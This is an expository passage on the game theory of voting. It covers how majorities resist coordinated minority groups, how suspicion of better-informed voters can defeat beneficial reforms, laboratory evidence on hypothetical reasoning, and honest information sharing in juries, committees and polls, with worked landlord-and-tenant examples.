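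This second objection does little to weaken the result about majority voting. Suppose all landlords have the same stakes. When they vote as a bloc to win in H, any change that helped some of them would help them all, so none of them has a reason to abandon the plan. The same is true of tenants who switch to a winning reply. Both plans are self-enforcing, so the cycle at 70 percent continues under the weaker test.

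It also matters little that the groups plan before seeing their signals. Han, Tao and colleagues distinguish between people who join a plan because it helps them on average and more cautious people who join only if it would help them whatever signal they received. A landlord who expects to lose in both states can join on either basis. Whether she receives h or l, she gains by winning in H and gives up nothing in L.

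The best objection is still that organising is difficult in practice, but it is more difficult for the tenants than for the landlords. A landlords' association only has to send its members one instruction, such as "vote for the tax", and does not need to collect their evidence. For the tenants' robust plan, someone must know how often each signal appears in each state and persuade one tenant in five to ignore their own signal. As Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues note, social media have made it much easier to organise votes, and political parties can do so on a large scale.

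A majority above the threshold benefits from a demanding test, because a plan that passes it is safe against small groups as well as large ones. The tenants still have to carry out the plan, and if they just followed their signals in the main example, even a 95 percent majority could lose in L. Below the threshold, the result is a weaker guide to what will happen. A fully organised minority could upset any plan the majority settled on, but a real minority might not be organised enough to try, or might not learn which way the majority was leaning until after the vote.

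## What if the minority can coordinate only in small groups?

In a town where 60 percent of residents are tenants, landlords who all act together may be able to upset any voting plan that suits the tenants. But many landlords may belong to no association, or to one of several. Han and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on bounded-size deviations, calculate how many voters must act together before the majority loses its protection. With the fairly good signals in their example, a quarter of this town's electorate, or five in every eight landlords, would have to act together.

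### Limiting the size of a group

The paper uses a kind of equilibrium that Han, Tao and colleagues proposed for games in which players have private information. In a *k-strong equilibrium*, no group of k or fewer voters can gain by changing their plans together. This is a Nash equilibrium when k is one and a strong equilibrium when k is the whole electorate. For large electorates, the paper again uses an approximate version, which expresses group size as a share of all voters.

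Han (2026), in *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting*, defends the limit by citing research on how many relationships people can maintain, how communication takes more effort as a team grows, and how individuals try less hard in larger groups. These constraints already apply to groups of tens or hundreds. In a city with a million voters, 12.5 percent of the electorate is 125,000 people, so a political party might be large enough to threaten the majority, but a circle of friends would not be.

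Han and colleagues also exclude *weakly dominated* plans. One plan weakly dominates another if it never serves the voter worse, whatever the others do, and sometimes serves her better. For example, a landlord's plan is weakly dominated if she votes as a tenant would, rejecting the tax after signal h and accepting it after l. Without this exclusion, a result could look stable only because landlords were voting against their own interests. Each would have almost no reason to change her plan, since one vote rarely changes the outcome.

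A tenant's plan passes the test if she always rejects after h or always accepts after l. A landlord's plan passes if she always accepts after h or always rejects after l. A landlord may therefore reject the tax whatever her signal, which would be the right choice for her if a tie were strong evidence for L.

### The largest group a majority can resist

In the paper's example, legislators disagree about inflation, but the same signals can be applied to the housing tax. Signal h appears with probability 0.7 in state H, where the tax raises rents, and signal l appears with probability 0.8 in state L, where the tax lowers them. The signal gap Δ is 0.5.

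The tenants need more than half of all votes to be for rejection in H and fewer than half in L. A group of landlords can attack by all voting to accept, to try to pass the tax in H, or by all voting to reject, to try to defeat it in L. Tenants have no reason to join either attack if they already get the right decision almost every time.

The number of landlords needed for an attack depends partly on how they were voting before. A landlord who was already rejecting the tax adds nothing to an attack in L, but takes a full vote away from rejection if she switches in H. The tenants also have to balance their margins in the two states, because a large margin in H doesn't help them if a small group can defeat them in L.

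For each majority share α, Han and colleagues find the voting pattern that can resist the largest group. In the formulas below, q is the probability of h in state L, here 0.2. They apply when signals are at least as accurate in L as in H. (Otherwise the two states swap roles.)

| Tenants' share of voters | Formula for the limit | Group size the tenants can resist in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% to 68.75% | Δ / [2(1 − q)] | Below 31.25% of the electorate |
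| 55.6% to 62.5% | Δ(α − ½) / q | Limit rises from 14% to 31.25% |
| 52.6% to 55.6% | A curve | Limit rises from 13.2% to 14% |
| 50% to 52.6% | Δα / 2 | Limit rises from 12.5% to 13.2% |

Above 68.75 percent, the tenants are safe from groups of any size, as Deng and colleagues had shown.

### Why the limit is flat and then falls steeply

Suppose 65 percent of residents are tenants and all the landlords vote to reject. To pass the tax in L, the tenants must supply 50 of every 100 votes for it, and they do best to cast these votes after signal l. That signal is three-eighths as common in H as in L, so the same plan produces only 18.75 votes for the tax in H, which is 31.25 short of half. That many landlords would have to switch to pass it.

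The limit stays flat because this calculation does not depend on the number of tenants. The plan works as long as tenants make up at least 62.5 percent of voters, so that enough of them receive signal l to cast 50 votes in L (0.8 × 62.5 = 50). A larger tenant group has more votes than it needs in L, so some tenants with signal l can reject the tax to strengthen their side in H. At 65 percent, about 4 percent of those with signal l do so.

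No other voting pattern can resist a group of 31.25 percent. To pass the tax in L even if the whole group voted against it, the remaining 68.75 percent would have to cast more than 50 votes for it. They would then also cast more than 18.75 votes for it in H, where the group could add its 31.25 votes and pass the tax.

This also explains why full safety begins when tenants make up 68.75 percent of the electorate and landlords the other 31.25 percent. Just below that tenant share, an attack needs nearly every landlord, and above it there are too few landlords to mount one.

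If tenants make up only 60 percent, the 40 percent who are landlords can still all vote to reject, so the tax passes in L only if fewer than ten tenants mistakenly reject it. Twelve of the 60 tenants are expected to receive h in L, so slightly more than one in six tenants with that signal must accept the tax anyway. Signal h is 3.5 times as common in H, so about 35 tenants reject the tax there. With the landlords' 40 votes, that makes 75 against the tax, 25 more than half.

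Each percentage point that the tenants lose to the landlords now lowers the limit by 2.5 points. The tenants must cast one fewer mistaken vote in L, which leaves them with 3.5 fewer correct votes in H, and the extra landlord's vote to reject makes up for only one of these.

### Why a bare majority still has some protection

If this pattern continued, a 51 percent majority could resist only groups smaller than 2.5 percent of the electorate. The majority can resist larger groups if the landlords divide their votes. Suppose 49 of every 100 residents are landlords, and about 27 of them always reject the tax while the other 22 always accept it. If all the tenants follow their signals, the tax receives about 37 percent of the vote in H and 63 percent in L, so a group needs 12.75 percent of the electorate to overturn either result.

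The landlords' votes largely cancel out, so the tenants no longer have to vote against their own evidence to offset a large bloc. Landlords who already accept the tax can't help pass it in H, and those who already reject it can't help defeat it in L. A small difference in size between the two camps corrects for the bias in the signals.

The tenants' votes shift the result by αΔ between the two states. Centring this shift on one half gives a margin of αΔ/2 in each state. As the tenants' share falls towards one half, the margin approaches Δ/4, or 12.5 percent of the electorate in the example. An attack would then need about a quarter of all landlords.

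Between 52.6 and 55.6 percent, the best pattern is more complicated. At 54 percent, about 25 of the 46 landlords always reject. The other 21 always accept after h, but accept only about 90 percent of the time after l. Because these 21 already reject occasionally, each can add slightly less than one vote to an attack in L. But most of these rejections occur in L, where the tenants want the tax to pass, so they reduce the tenants' margin.

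If landlords in this second camp accept with probability x after signal l, and p is the probability of h in H, the limit is

Δ(α − ½ + x/2) / {[q + (1 − q)x] × [1 + p + (1 − p)x]}.

The best x balances the two effects. It rises from about 0.75 to 1 as the tenants' share falls from 55.6 to 52.6 percent. The size of the second camp also changes, so the limit follows a curve.

### How the quality of evidence changes the limits

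Better signals reduce the majority needed for full safety and let a majority below that size resist larger groups. The next table applies the formulas to the signals Han and colleagues use to illustrate the curve.

| Probability of h in H | Probability of l in L | Majority needed for full safety | Limit just below full safety | Limit for a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 15% |
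| 0.7 | 0.8 | 68.75% | 31.25% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 72.2% | 27.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 2.5% |

When signals are equally accurate in both states, as in the first row, the flat and curved parts disappear. Greater bias lengthens the flat part. If the bias is strong enough, as in the third row, the last straight part disappears and the limit for a bare majority is slightly more than a quarter of the signal gap.

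A bare majority always has some protection against small groups, but sometimes only a little. With the weak signals in the last row, landlords who organised one voter in 40 could upset its plan.

### A good equilibrium exists, but will voters find it?

By the theorem, if no group can reach the limit, some equilibrium gives the majority the right decision with probability approaching one. The theorem does not show that voters will reach this equilibrium. Han proves that a bad equilibrium also exists whenever groups can include no more than half the electorate. For example, everyone might vote to reject the tax. No group of less than half the electorate can change that result, even in L, where most residents would want the tax.

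If a coordinating group can include more than half the electorate, the bad equilibria disappear, because enough tenants can act together to cancel all the votes outside their group and still have members left to decide the result. But the good equilibria disappear too, unless the tenants' majority is large enough for full safety. With the signals in the main example, the possibilities are as follows.

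| Largest possible group | Tenants are 60% of voters | Tenants are 75% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Good and bad equilibria | Good and bad equilibria |
| 25% to 50% | Only bad equilibria | Good and bad equilibria |
| Above 50% | No equilibrium | Only good equilibria |

Easier organisation therefore harms a 60 percent majority but can help a 75 percent majority, because its members can then escape a bad equilibrium together.

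The good equilibria also require voters to know a lot about one another. In the 60 percent case, the tenants' plan works because they expect every landlord to reject the tax. If the tenants followed their signals instead, 52 percent of residents would reject the tax in L and the tenants would lose. If the tenants kept to their plan but the landlords all voted to accept, the tax would pass in H with about 65 percent of the vote.

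Landlords have little reason to vote as the equilibrium prescribes, because they lose in both states and so most changes in how they vote would leave them no worse off. Suppose two associations each include 20 percent of the electorate. Neither can pass the tax in H alone, but if both happen to tell their members to accept it, the tax passes. The equilibrium test covers only changes by one group at a time, so it does not cover this case.

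The protection can also disappear when everyone votes on their evidence. If everybody in the town with 51 percent tenants followed their signals, about 50.4 percent would reject the tax in H and 49.4 percent in L. In a large enough electorate, the tenants would still win in both states. But a group of landlords smaller than 2 percent of the electorate could pass the tax in H by agreeing to vote for it whatever their signals. The limit of 12.75 percent applies only if landlords ignore their evidence and split in roughly the right proportions.

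Chance matters too, especially when a group is close to the limit. Suppose tenants make up 60 percent of voters and choose a plan to resist a group of 20 percent. They can leave themselves a margin of about one percentage point in each state. If the group tried to pass the tax in H, the tenants would defeat it about 80 percent of the time in a town of 1,000 and 99.8 percent of the time in a town of 10,000.

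Han and colleagues assume that landlords and tenants have equally good signals. Better signals would not help a small group of landlords much in the patterns where landlords ignore their signals, because the limit is already calculated for a group whose members all vote against the tenants in the state it attacks. But the more the other landlords know, the less plausible it is that they would all reject the tax, or divide into two fixed camps, without using what they know.

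If the landlords knew the state for certain, voting against their knowledge would be a dominated plan, and these patterns would no longer be equilibria. In a town with 60 percent tenants, the tenants' share times their signal gap is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the landlords. The landlords would then prevent the tenants from getting the right decision in both states by voting on what they know, without organising.

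## Can suspicion of better-informed voters turn a majority against its own interest?

Tenants can vote down a policy that every one of them expects to benefit from, even when there are no landlords with opposing interests involved. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows how this can happen when a few voters may have learned how the policy will affect them. The other voters then treat support for it as a sign that somebody else will get the gains. Zero-sum thinking usually means a general belief that one person's gain is another's loss. In this model, fully rational voters act as if they held that belief, even though the policy's gains exceed its losses.

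### Voting against an expected gain

The paper's main example has three voters, Ann, Bella and Carol. Suppose they are tenants voting on a reform of the housing tax. The reform will help two of them, who each gain 2 units, and hurt the third, who loses 3. If they reject it, nothing changes. The unknown state is now which of the three will lose, and each is equally likely to be the loser.

Each tenant has two chances in three of gaining 2 and one in three of losing 3, so she expects to gain a third of a unit. All three would therefore vote for the reform if nobody could learn more. If everybody knew the state, the reform would still pass by two votes to one, so passing it is also the informed majority decision.

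Now suppose each tenant has an independent 10 percent chance of privately learning whether she will gain or lose. Those who find out vote accordingly. Suppose also that tenants who learn nothing vote against the reform. Ann has learned nothing and is deciding whether to vote against it too.

1. Her vote matters only if Bella and Carol split. Suppose Bella votes for the reform and Carol against it.
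2. Only a tenant who knows that she will gain votes for the reform, so Bella must have one of the two gains.
3. Ann and Carol are left with one gain and one loss. Carol probably voted against the reform because she knows nothing either, in which case Ann's chance of gaining is one half.
4. Carol may instead have voted against it because she knows that she will lose, which would mean that Ann gains. But few tenants know anything, so this is unlikely.

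Out of every 19 such ties, the average numbers are:

| Who will lose | What Carol knows | Number of ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nothing | 9 |
| Carol | Nothing | 9 |
| Carol | That she will lose | 1 |

Ann gains in 10 of the 19, or about 53 percent. Because she stands to lose one and a half times as much as she might gain, she needs at least a 60 percent chance of gaining to want the reform, so she votes against it. Bella and Carol reason the same way when they know nothing, so this is an equilibrium.

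The reform now passes only if both tenants who would gain from it know that they would, which happens 1 percent of the time. About 73 percent of the time, none of the three is informed, and they unanimously reject a reform that each expects to benefit from.

If each tenant learns with probability λ whether she will gain or lose, Ann's chance of gaining in a tie is 1/(2 − λ). This is below 60 percent when λ is less than one third. When λ is higher, Carol's opposition is more likely to mean that she is the loser, which reassures Ann.

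### The same tenants can also trust one another

Suppose instead that tenants who know nothing vote for the reform. Bella and Carol can then split their votes only if one of them knows that she will lose. In that case Ann will gain, so she votes for the reform too. This is also an equilibrium, and the reform always passes because at most one tenant votes against it.

| What tenants may know | How uninformed tenants vote | Chance that the reform passes |
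|---|---|---|
| Nothing | For | 100% |
| 10% chance each of learning, in private | For | 100% |
| 10% chance each of learning, in public | Depends on the news | 84% |
| 10% chance each of learning, in private | Against | 1% |

Public news can still defeat the reform. If everybody hears only that Bella will gain, Ann and Carol each have an even chance of gaining and vote against it. But this happens less often as information becomes rarer, and the reform's chance of passing approaches 100 percent, whereas in the last row it approaches zero. The results differ because tenants can see that nobody knows anything only when news is public.

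### When good news for others is bad news

Ann's suspicion depends on there being exactly two gains to share. If the number of gainers is uncertain, Bella's good news lowers Ann's chance of gaining because Bella has taken one of the gains, but also raises it by making it more likely that many people will gain.

Ali and colleagues turn this into a general condition for a group with an odd number n of voters who all start with the same prospects. Let V(k) be an uninformed voter's expected gain from the reform if exactly k of the others have received good news and nobody has received bad news. The choice is *adversely correlated* if V(k) is negative for at least one k from 1 to (n − 1)/2. The upper limit is the number of other votes for the reform when a voter is pivotal. If V(k) is positive for every k in this range, the choice is *advantageously correlated*.

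Their main theorem concerns a group of fixed size in which informed voters become increasingly rare. If the choice is adversely correlated, the reform fails with probability approaching one in at least one equilibrium, though they also prove that there is always an equilibrium in which it passes. If the choice is not adversely correlated, the reform passes with probability approaching one in every equilibrium.

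The definition leaves out bad news because, when information is rare, people who vote against the reform almost certainly know nothing. Kim and Fey assume that voters' types are independent, as does Bhattacharya in his condition on how news changes votes. Here the types are linked, since one tenant's gain changes the chance that another tenant gains.

With three tenants, k can only be 1. In the next table, each tenant's initial chance of gaining stays at two-thirds, but the certainty about the number of gainers varies.

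| Chance that one, two or three tenants gain | Ann's chance of gaining if Bella has good news | Ann's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 50% | −0.50 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 55% | −0.25 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 65% | +0.25 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 75% | +0.75 |

Bella is certain to gain if all three voters do, but has only a one-in-three chance if just one does. News that she will gain therefore makes it more likely that all three will. Once the chance that all three gain exceeds 20 percent, this outweighs the bad news for the others that a single gainer would have to be Bella, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

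In larger groups, the effect of good news can change direction as more people receive it. Suppose there are seven tenants. Exactly four of them gain with probability 0.9, and all seven gain with probability 0.1. The stakes are the same as before, so a tenant still needs a 60 percent chance of gaining.

| Other tenants with good news | Chance that an uninformed tenant gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% |
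| 1 | 58.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% |
| 3 | 62.0% |

If all the uninformed tenants voted against the reform, a tie among the other six would mean that three of them had good news. It would then be fairly likely that everybody gains, so an uninformed tenant would want to vote for the reform. For such cases, Ali and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which tenants with the same prospects vote differently. When uninformed, one "sanguine" tenant votes for the reform and six "suspicious" tenants vote against it. If the others tie, a suspicious tenant attributes one of the three supporting votes to the sanguine tenant and two to good news, so she votes against the reform. The sanguine tenant attributes all three to good news, so she votes for it. When nobody is informed, the reform gets one vote out of seven.

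Voters may seem unlikely to settle into such roles. Ali and colleagues find that the reform can still fail if uninformed voters must all behave alike, but only under a stricter condition.

### How rare must informed voters be?

With three tenants, suspicion can sustain itself only if fewer than a third are informed on average. In a large electorate, the limit in the same example rises to two-thirds, so suspicion can persist even when most residents know exactly how the reform will affect them.

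Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 residents will gain 2 units each from a reform and the other 1,000 will lose 3, and 60 percent of each group know which group they are in. If the informed losers and all the uninformed residents vote against the reform, it gets only the 1,200 votes of the informed gainers and fails. An uninformed resident who imagines a tie must suppose that about 1,500 people voted for the reform, all of them informed gainers. The opponents would then be 500 gainers and 1,000 losers. About 600 of those losers are informed, which leaves 500 gainers and 400 losers among the uninformed. This puts an uninformed resident's chance of gaining at about 56 percent, below the 60 percent needed to justify risking a loss of 3 for a gain of 2.

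In the supplement to the paper, Ali and colleagues prove that when a fixed share q of a large electorate gains, the failure can occur if

loss per loser ÷ gain per gainer > (q − ½) / (1 − q).

The limit is one half if two-thirds of residents gain, and four if nine-tenths gain. When the ratio of loss to gain exceeds the limit, the bad equilibrium exists as long as the share of informed voters is below 1 − (limit/ratio). In the example, the ratio is 1.5, so the share must be below 1 − 0.5/1.5, or two-thirds. When the ratio is at or below the limit, the reform passes in every equilibrium, whatever the size of the electorate.

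Compensation can therefore prevent the failure by reducing the ratio, and Ali and colleagues suggest combining trade agreements with retraining for displaced workers. But the compensation may have to be large. In the example, each gainer would need to give up 1.33 of their 2 units to cover eight-ninths of every loser's loss.

Whether a choice is adversely correlated also depends on the kind of news voters might receive. If they can learn only how many residents will gain, good news for one is good news for all, so adverse correlation is impossible. If they can learn only who is likely to gain, the choice is adversely correlated whenever the possible loss is large enough compared with the gain, even for some reforms that voters still expect to benefit from. Reporting on who wins and loses from a policy can therefore do harm that reporting on its overall effects does not.

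### Harm without deception

Nobody in this model misreports. Tenants who know how the reform will affect them vote for what they want, and they cannot influence anyone's beliefs because everyone votes at the same time. The harm comes from what Ann infers from votes she only imagines.

Informed gainers are among those harmed. If Bella knows that she will gain, she wants Ann to vote for the reform, but the possibility that Bella knows something discourages Ann from doing so. The tenant who would have lost 3 units benefits, though she may not know it. To protect themselves, the tenants would need evidence that supporters of the reform know no more than they do. Checking what landlords tell them would help against a false rumour about rents, but here there is no false statement to expose.

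The swing voter's curse leads uninformed voters to leave a decision to those who know more. Ann can't safely do this, because the people who know more may be competing with her for the same gains. Ali and colleagues note that the bad equilibrium would still exist if voters could abstain, since an uninformed voter would rather vote against the informed supporters than abstain.

A campaign can encourage this suspicion without saying anything false about the policy. Before the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union, many prominent people supported membership, and the Leave campaign cited their opposition to leaving as evidence that leaving would benefit ordinary citizens. Here suspicion worked against the status quo, which most analysts had concluded was good for British workers and consumers.

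Ali and colleagues add to the model an elite minority that is more likely to benefit from the policy. Its members support the policy even when they know nothing, because good news for ordinary voters implies that the elite will gain too. Ordinary voters fear that the elite and other ordinary voters will take the gains first, and this fear grows with the size of the elite.

They also use the American bank bailout of 2008 to illustrate the theory, though neither this case nor the earlier one tests it. The House of Representatives rejected the 700-billion-dollar plan on 29 September, amid protests against a transfer from "Main Street to Wall Street", and Congress passed it within days, after a stock market collapse. They interpret the collapse as news about the whole economy that made people worry less about who would gain. But the collapse also made the bailout look more valuable to nearly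 everyone, so legislators could have changed their minds without inferring anything from other people's support.

### Do voters draw conclusions from imagined ties?

To reason this way, Ann has to work out what a tie would imply before she knows whether there will be one. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) tested whether people can do this in a task with no conflict of interest and very little arithmetic.

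In an experiment at New York University, each student voted alongside two computers on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten. The student knew how many of the balls were red and how many blue, but did not see the one drawn. The computers saw it and followed a rule the student knew. If the ball was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a certain probability and red otherwise. The student earned 2 dollars if the majority chose the right colour.

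A student's vote changes the result only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. The student should therefore always vote blue, even if most of the balls are red. For example, suppose seven of the ten balls are red and each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue. The student then wins 92.5 percent of the time by voting blue and 77.5 percent by voting red. Students played 45 rounds with different jars and rules, sometimes with the roles of the colours reversed.

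| What students could see | Number of students | Share who failed to vote strategically |
|---|---|---|
| No votes, and no results until the end | 60 | 79% |
| No votes, but full results after each round | 58 | 50% |
| The computers' votes before their own | 58 | 22% |

Most students could therefore interpret a disagreement they saw, but not one they had to imagine. Experience with visible votes did not help much. When Esponda and Vespa later asked the third group for advice on voting without seeing the computers' votes, only 21 percent gave the right advice. Two questions that hinted at the importance of ties had no significant effect. Among students who saw no results, a full written explanation raised the share who voted strategically from 28 to 57 percent.

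Changing the jar and the rule every round could have confused people, so Esponda and Vespa ran another version with 59 students in which both stayed the same. These students also saw the full history of results, but only 49 percent had learned to vote strategically by round 40.

These results seem to conflict with those of Battaglini and colleagues, whose uninformed students often cancelled out partisan votes as the theory predicted. Esponda and Vespa argue that earlier experiments could not reveal how people were reasoning, since a student might abstain out of respect for those who know more, or vote against her own signal to avoid responsibility for the decision. Later work supports the view that the main difficulty is reasoning about hypothetical events. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2024) found that several classic mistakes arise largely because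 people do not focus on the cases in which their choice matters. Aina, Amelio and Bruett found that people consider hypothetical signals less informative than actual ones.

Tenants who fail to reason about ties would protect the reform, because a tenant who considers only her own prospects expects to gain and votes for it. With 10 percent of the 3,000 residents informed, the reform would pass if just over 48 percent of the uninformed voted this way. If people failed to reason about ties as often as they did in the laboratory, that share would be reached. The slight preference for sincere voting that Laslier and Weibull describe would also protect the reform, because even when 60 percent of residents are informed, the relevant tie has less than one chance in a trillion trillion trillion.

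The experiments don't rule out a larger role for suspicion when people can see who supports a policy, as in a legislature with open votes or a campaign full of endorsements. Ann does not have to imagine a tie if she has watched Bella vote for the reform and Carol vote against it. People may also be suspicious by inclination. Ali and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment they ran with Tergiman, in which participants distrusted better-informed partners with conflicting interests but also failed to trust those who shared their interests. If that tendency is common, voters might reject policies even when the choice is advantageously correlated and careful reasoning would lead them to trust the supporters.

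### Resistance that needs no such reasoning

A reform that would benefit most people can also fail because too few of them know they will gain. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains opposition to reform this way without assuming that voters learn from one another.

Suppose 40 of 100 residents know that a reform will bring them 2 units each. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 2 units and 40 will lose 1.5, but none of them knows which group they belong to. Each of these 60 expects to lose a third of a unit, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would produce a net gain of 60 units. If a government introduced it anyway, the 20 winners among them would discover that they had gained, and 60 residents would then vote to keep it. According to a 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform*, support may grow further because people move into the activities that benefit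 from the reform.

These voters are right to oppose the reform, given what they know. Thinking more about hypothetical ties would not change their minds, and neither would proof that their neighbours were equally ignorant. Ann, by contrast, votes against a reform she expects to benefit from. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two explanations by asking uninformed opponents, in private, whether they expect to gain.

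Another explanation is that some people are more inclined to zero-sum thinking than others. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed 20,400 US residents and treated zero-sum thinking as a mindset. People with a stronger zero-sum mindset were more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. A mindset should affect a person's views on many issues. If suspicion instead comes from the reasoning that Ali and colleagues describe, the same person should be suspicious of a policy with a fixed number of gains to share, but much less suspicious of one that will probably help either nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

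## Do polls and discussion before the vote help the majority or the minority?

Ann voted against a reform she expected to benefit from because of what she imagined about Bella's and Carol's votes. The three tenants could have talked before voting. Usually none of them knows how the reform will affect her, and if each says so, all three vote for it. But Bella may have learned that she will be the loser. If she admits this, Ann and Carol know that they will gain, and they outvote her. If she claims instead that she will gain, and they believe her, Ann and Carol each have only an even chance of gaining, so they reject the reform and Bella avoids her loss.

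Polls and debates can help a group by spreading private evidence, but they also give people with other interests a chance to misreport. Their effect depends largely on whether the members would still agree after pooling everything they know.

### When jurors share their evidence honestly

In the earlier jury example, each of three jurors has a signal that is right 80 percent of the time and wants to convict only if at least 70 percent sure of guilt. Under unanimity, a juror whose signal points to innocence has reason to vote to convict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) lets jurors communicate before they vote. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the jurors receive their signals, an honest show of hands has four possible results.

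| Signals of guilt | Probability of guilt | Juror who needs 70% | Juror who needs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | Convict | Convict |
| 2 | 80% | Convict | Acquit |
| 1 | 20% | Acquit | Acquit |
| 0 | 2% | Acquit | Acquit |

If all three jurors need to be 70 percent sure, they agree in every row. Nobody gains by lying, and each can vote for the verdict they believe in. Their standards can differ, because anyone who needs between 20 and 80 percent certainty would reach the same verdicts. Coughlan identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, either because jurors can communicate or because a split jury leads to a mistrial. When these conditions hold, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule, although it had looked like one of the worst without communication or mistrials.

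Suppose one juror needs to be 90 percent sure, and the other two know it. Under majority rule, those two will convict if the show of hands reveals at least two signals of guilt. The strict juror's answer matters only when exactly one of the other two has a signal of guilt. In that case she wants an acquittal even if her own signal points to guilt. So she reports innocence whatever her signal is, and the others learn nothing from her.

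In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) report Coughlan's result that honest sharing followed by sincere voting is impossible in the classical jury model when members could still disagree after sharing. They find that it is possible in a richer model, where the consistency of the pieces of evidence with one another also matters.

Weak evidence makes disagreement more likely. If the signals were right only 60 percent of the time, three signals of guilt would make guilt about 77 percent likely. A juror who needs 70 percent to convict would then disagree with one who needs 80 percent, although the two would never have disagreed with stronger signals.

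Landlords and tenants with equal stakes in the two states disagree about the housing tax whatever the evidence shows. A landlord who expects tenants to believe her does best by reporting the opposite of her signal. If the tenants know that she is a landlord, they can reverse her answer and learn her signal, so she can't keep reporting the opposite. In equilibrium, her answers give them no useful information.

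### Why it can help not to know what others want

Austen-Smith and Feddersen argue in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (2005) that a committee will share all its information only if members are uncertain about one another's preferences. Their companion paper, *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, describes a typical case. Each member knows their own bias and has noisy evidence about which option is better by a standard they all accept. They all speak at the same time and then vote.

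The jury example shows how uncertainty about other jurors' standards can encourage honesty. Suppose each juror is equally likely to be lenient, needing 70 percent certainty to convict, or strict, needing 90 percent, and only that juror knows which. Under majority rule, a strict juror with a signal of guilt might consider hiding it. If both colleagues are lenient, hiding it can prevent a conviction when only two of the three signals point to guilt, too few for her to want one. But if both are strict, hiding it can lead them to acquit when all three signals point to guilt and even she would want to convict. With these numbers, the risk outweighs the benefit, so she does better to share her signal.

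A lenient juror with a signal of innocence could claim that her signal was guilt. This could persuade two strict colleagues to convict on two signals of guilt, which she would welcome. But if both colleagues are lenient, her lie might lead them to convict on only one, so she too does better to be honest. In this example, complete honesty is an equilibrium under majority rule as long as each juror's chance of being strict is between about 46 and 76 percent.

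Under unanimity, the lenient juror can exaggerate safely, because if her lie persuades lenient colleagues to convict on too little evidence, she can still block the conviction with her own vote. She therefore benefits from lying if there is any chance that a colleague is strict. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that full honesty is possible under unanimity only if everyone knows that all members always share the same preferences. A committee that can be fully honest under unanimity can also be fully honest under any other rule, but the reverse is not true.

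These results concern claims that nobody can check. If members can produce verifiable evidence, requiring a unanimous vote can encourage them to disclose it, and uncertainty about preferences can discourage them.

Uncertainty does much less to encourage honesty between landlords and tenants. On a committee of three, with equal stakes and equally accurate signals, both groups are willing to be honest only if each colleague is as likely to be a landlord as a tenant. If tenants are more common, a landlord who shares her evidence is more likely to help people who want the opposite of what she wants. In a town where everyone knows that tenants are the majority, she has a clear reason to mislead them.

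### Why people answer honestly in small polls but not in large ones

Even people with fairly similar interests may mislead a pollster if enough others are answering. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, study a policymaker who polls some constituents and then chooses a policy. In this model, which Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2008) describe in detail in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling*, each constituent has a private signal with two possible values and gives one of two answers. The policy can take any value on a scale, and the policymaker's own views are at the population's median.

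The size of a rent subsidy could be such a policy. Everyone wants a larger subsidy when the need is greater, but some people want a larger one than others do at every level of need. This conflict is milder than the one between landlords and tenants, who respond to the same news in opposite ways.

Suppose an official wants the subsidy, on a scale from 0 to 100, to match the percentage of residents whose rents are rising. Every percentage is equally likely beforehand, and the people polled know only whether their own rent is rising. If all of them answer honestly, the official's best estimate is

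100 × (number of "yes" answers + 1) ÷ (number of answers + 2).

One resident's rent is not rising, but she wants the subsidy to be five points higher than the official does. If everyone else answers the poll honestly, whether she does too depends on how many people are polled.

| People polled | Effect of changing one answer | Distance from her ideal if honest | Distance if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|
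| 3 | 20 points | 5 points | 15 points |
| 8 | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| 98 | 1 point | 5 points | 4 points |

In a small poll, a lie would raise the subsidy far beyond what she wants, but in a large one it would move the subsidy only slightly, and always in the direction she prefers. She therefore lies if the poll includes more than eight people. In the general model, Morgan and Stocken find that full honesty is an equilibrium in a small poll but not in a large one. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that even a small poll must draw on people with fairly similar views.

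A large poll can still be informative. In equilibrium, centrists answer truthfully, and extremists give the answer that suits their bias whatever their signal. As the poll grows, the group who answer truthfully narrows to people closer and closer to the official's own position. Their share of respondents approaches zero, but their number grows without limit, so the official can learn the state. This requires enough people on both sides of the official. If the official's views are far from everyone else's, even a very large poll cannot reveal everything.

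A reader who assumes that every answer is honest will misjudge both the result and the margin of error. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether their rent is rising, and 500 always say yes, 300 always say no and 200 answer honestly. If rents are rising for 30 percent of residents, about 560 people will say yes. That is 56 percent, with an apparent margin of error of about three points. Someone who knows the size of each group can subtract the 500 automatic yeses and estimate the true figure from the other 60, since 60 out of 200 is 30 percent. But only the 200 honest answers carry information about rents, so the margin is actually about six points. Morgan and Stocken construct estimators that correct for strategic answers, although a pollster would first have to know a lot about respondents' biases.

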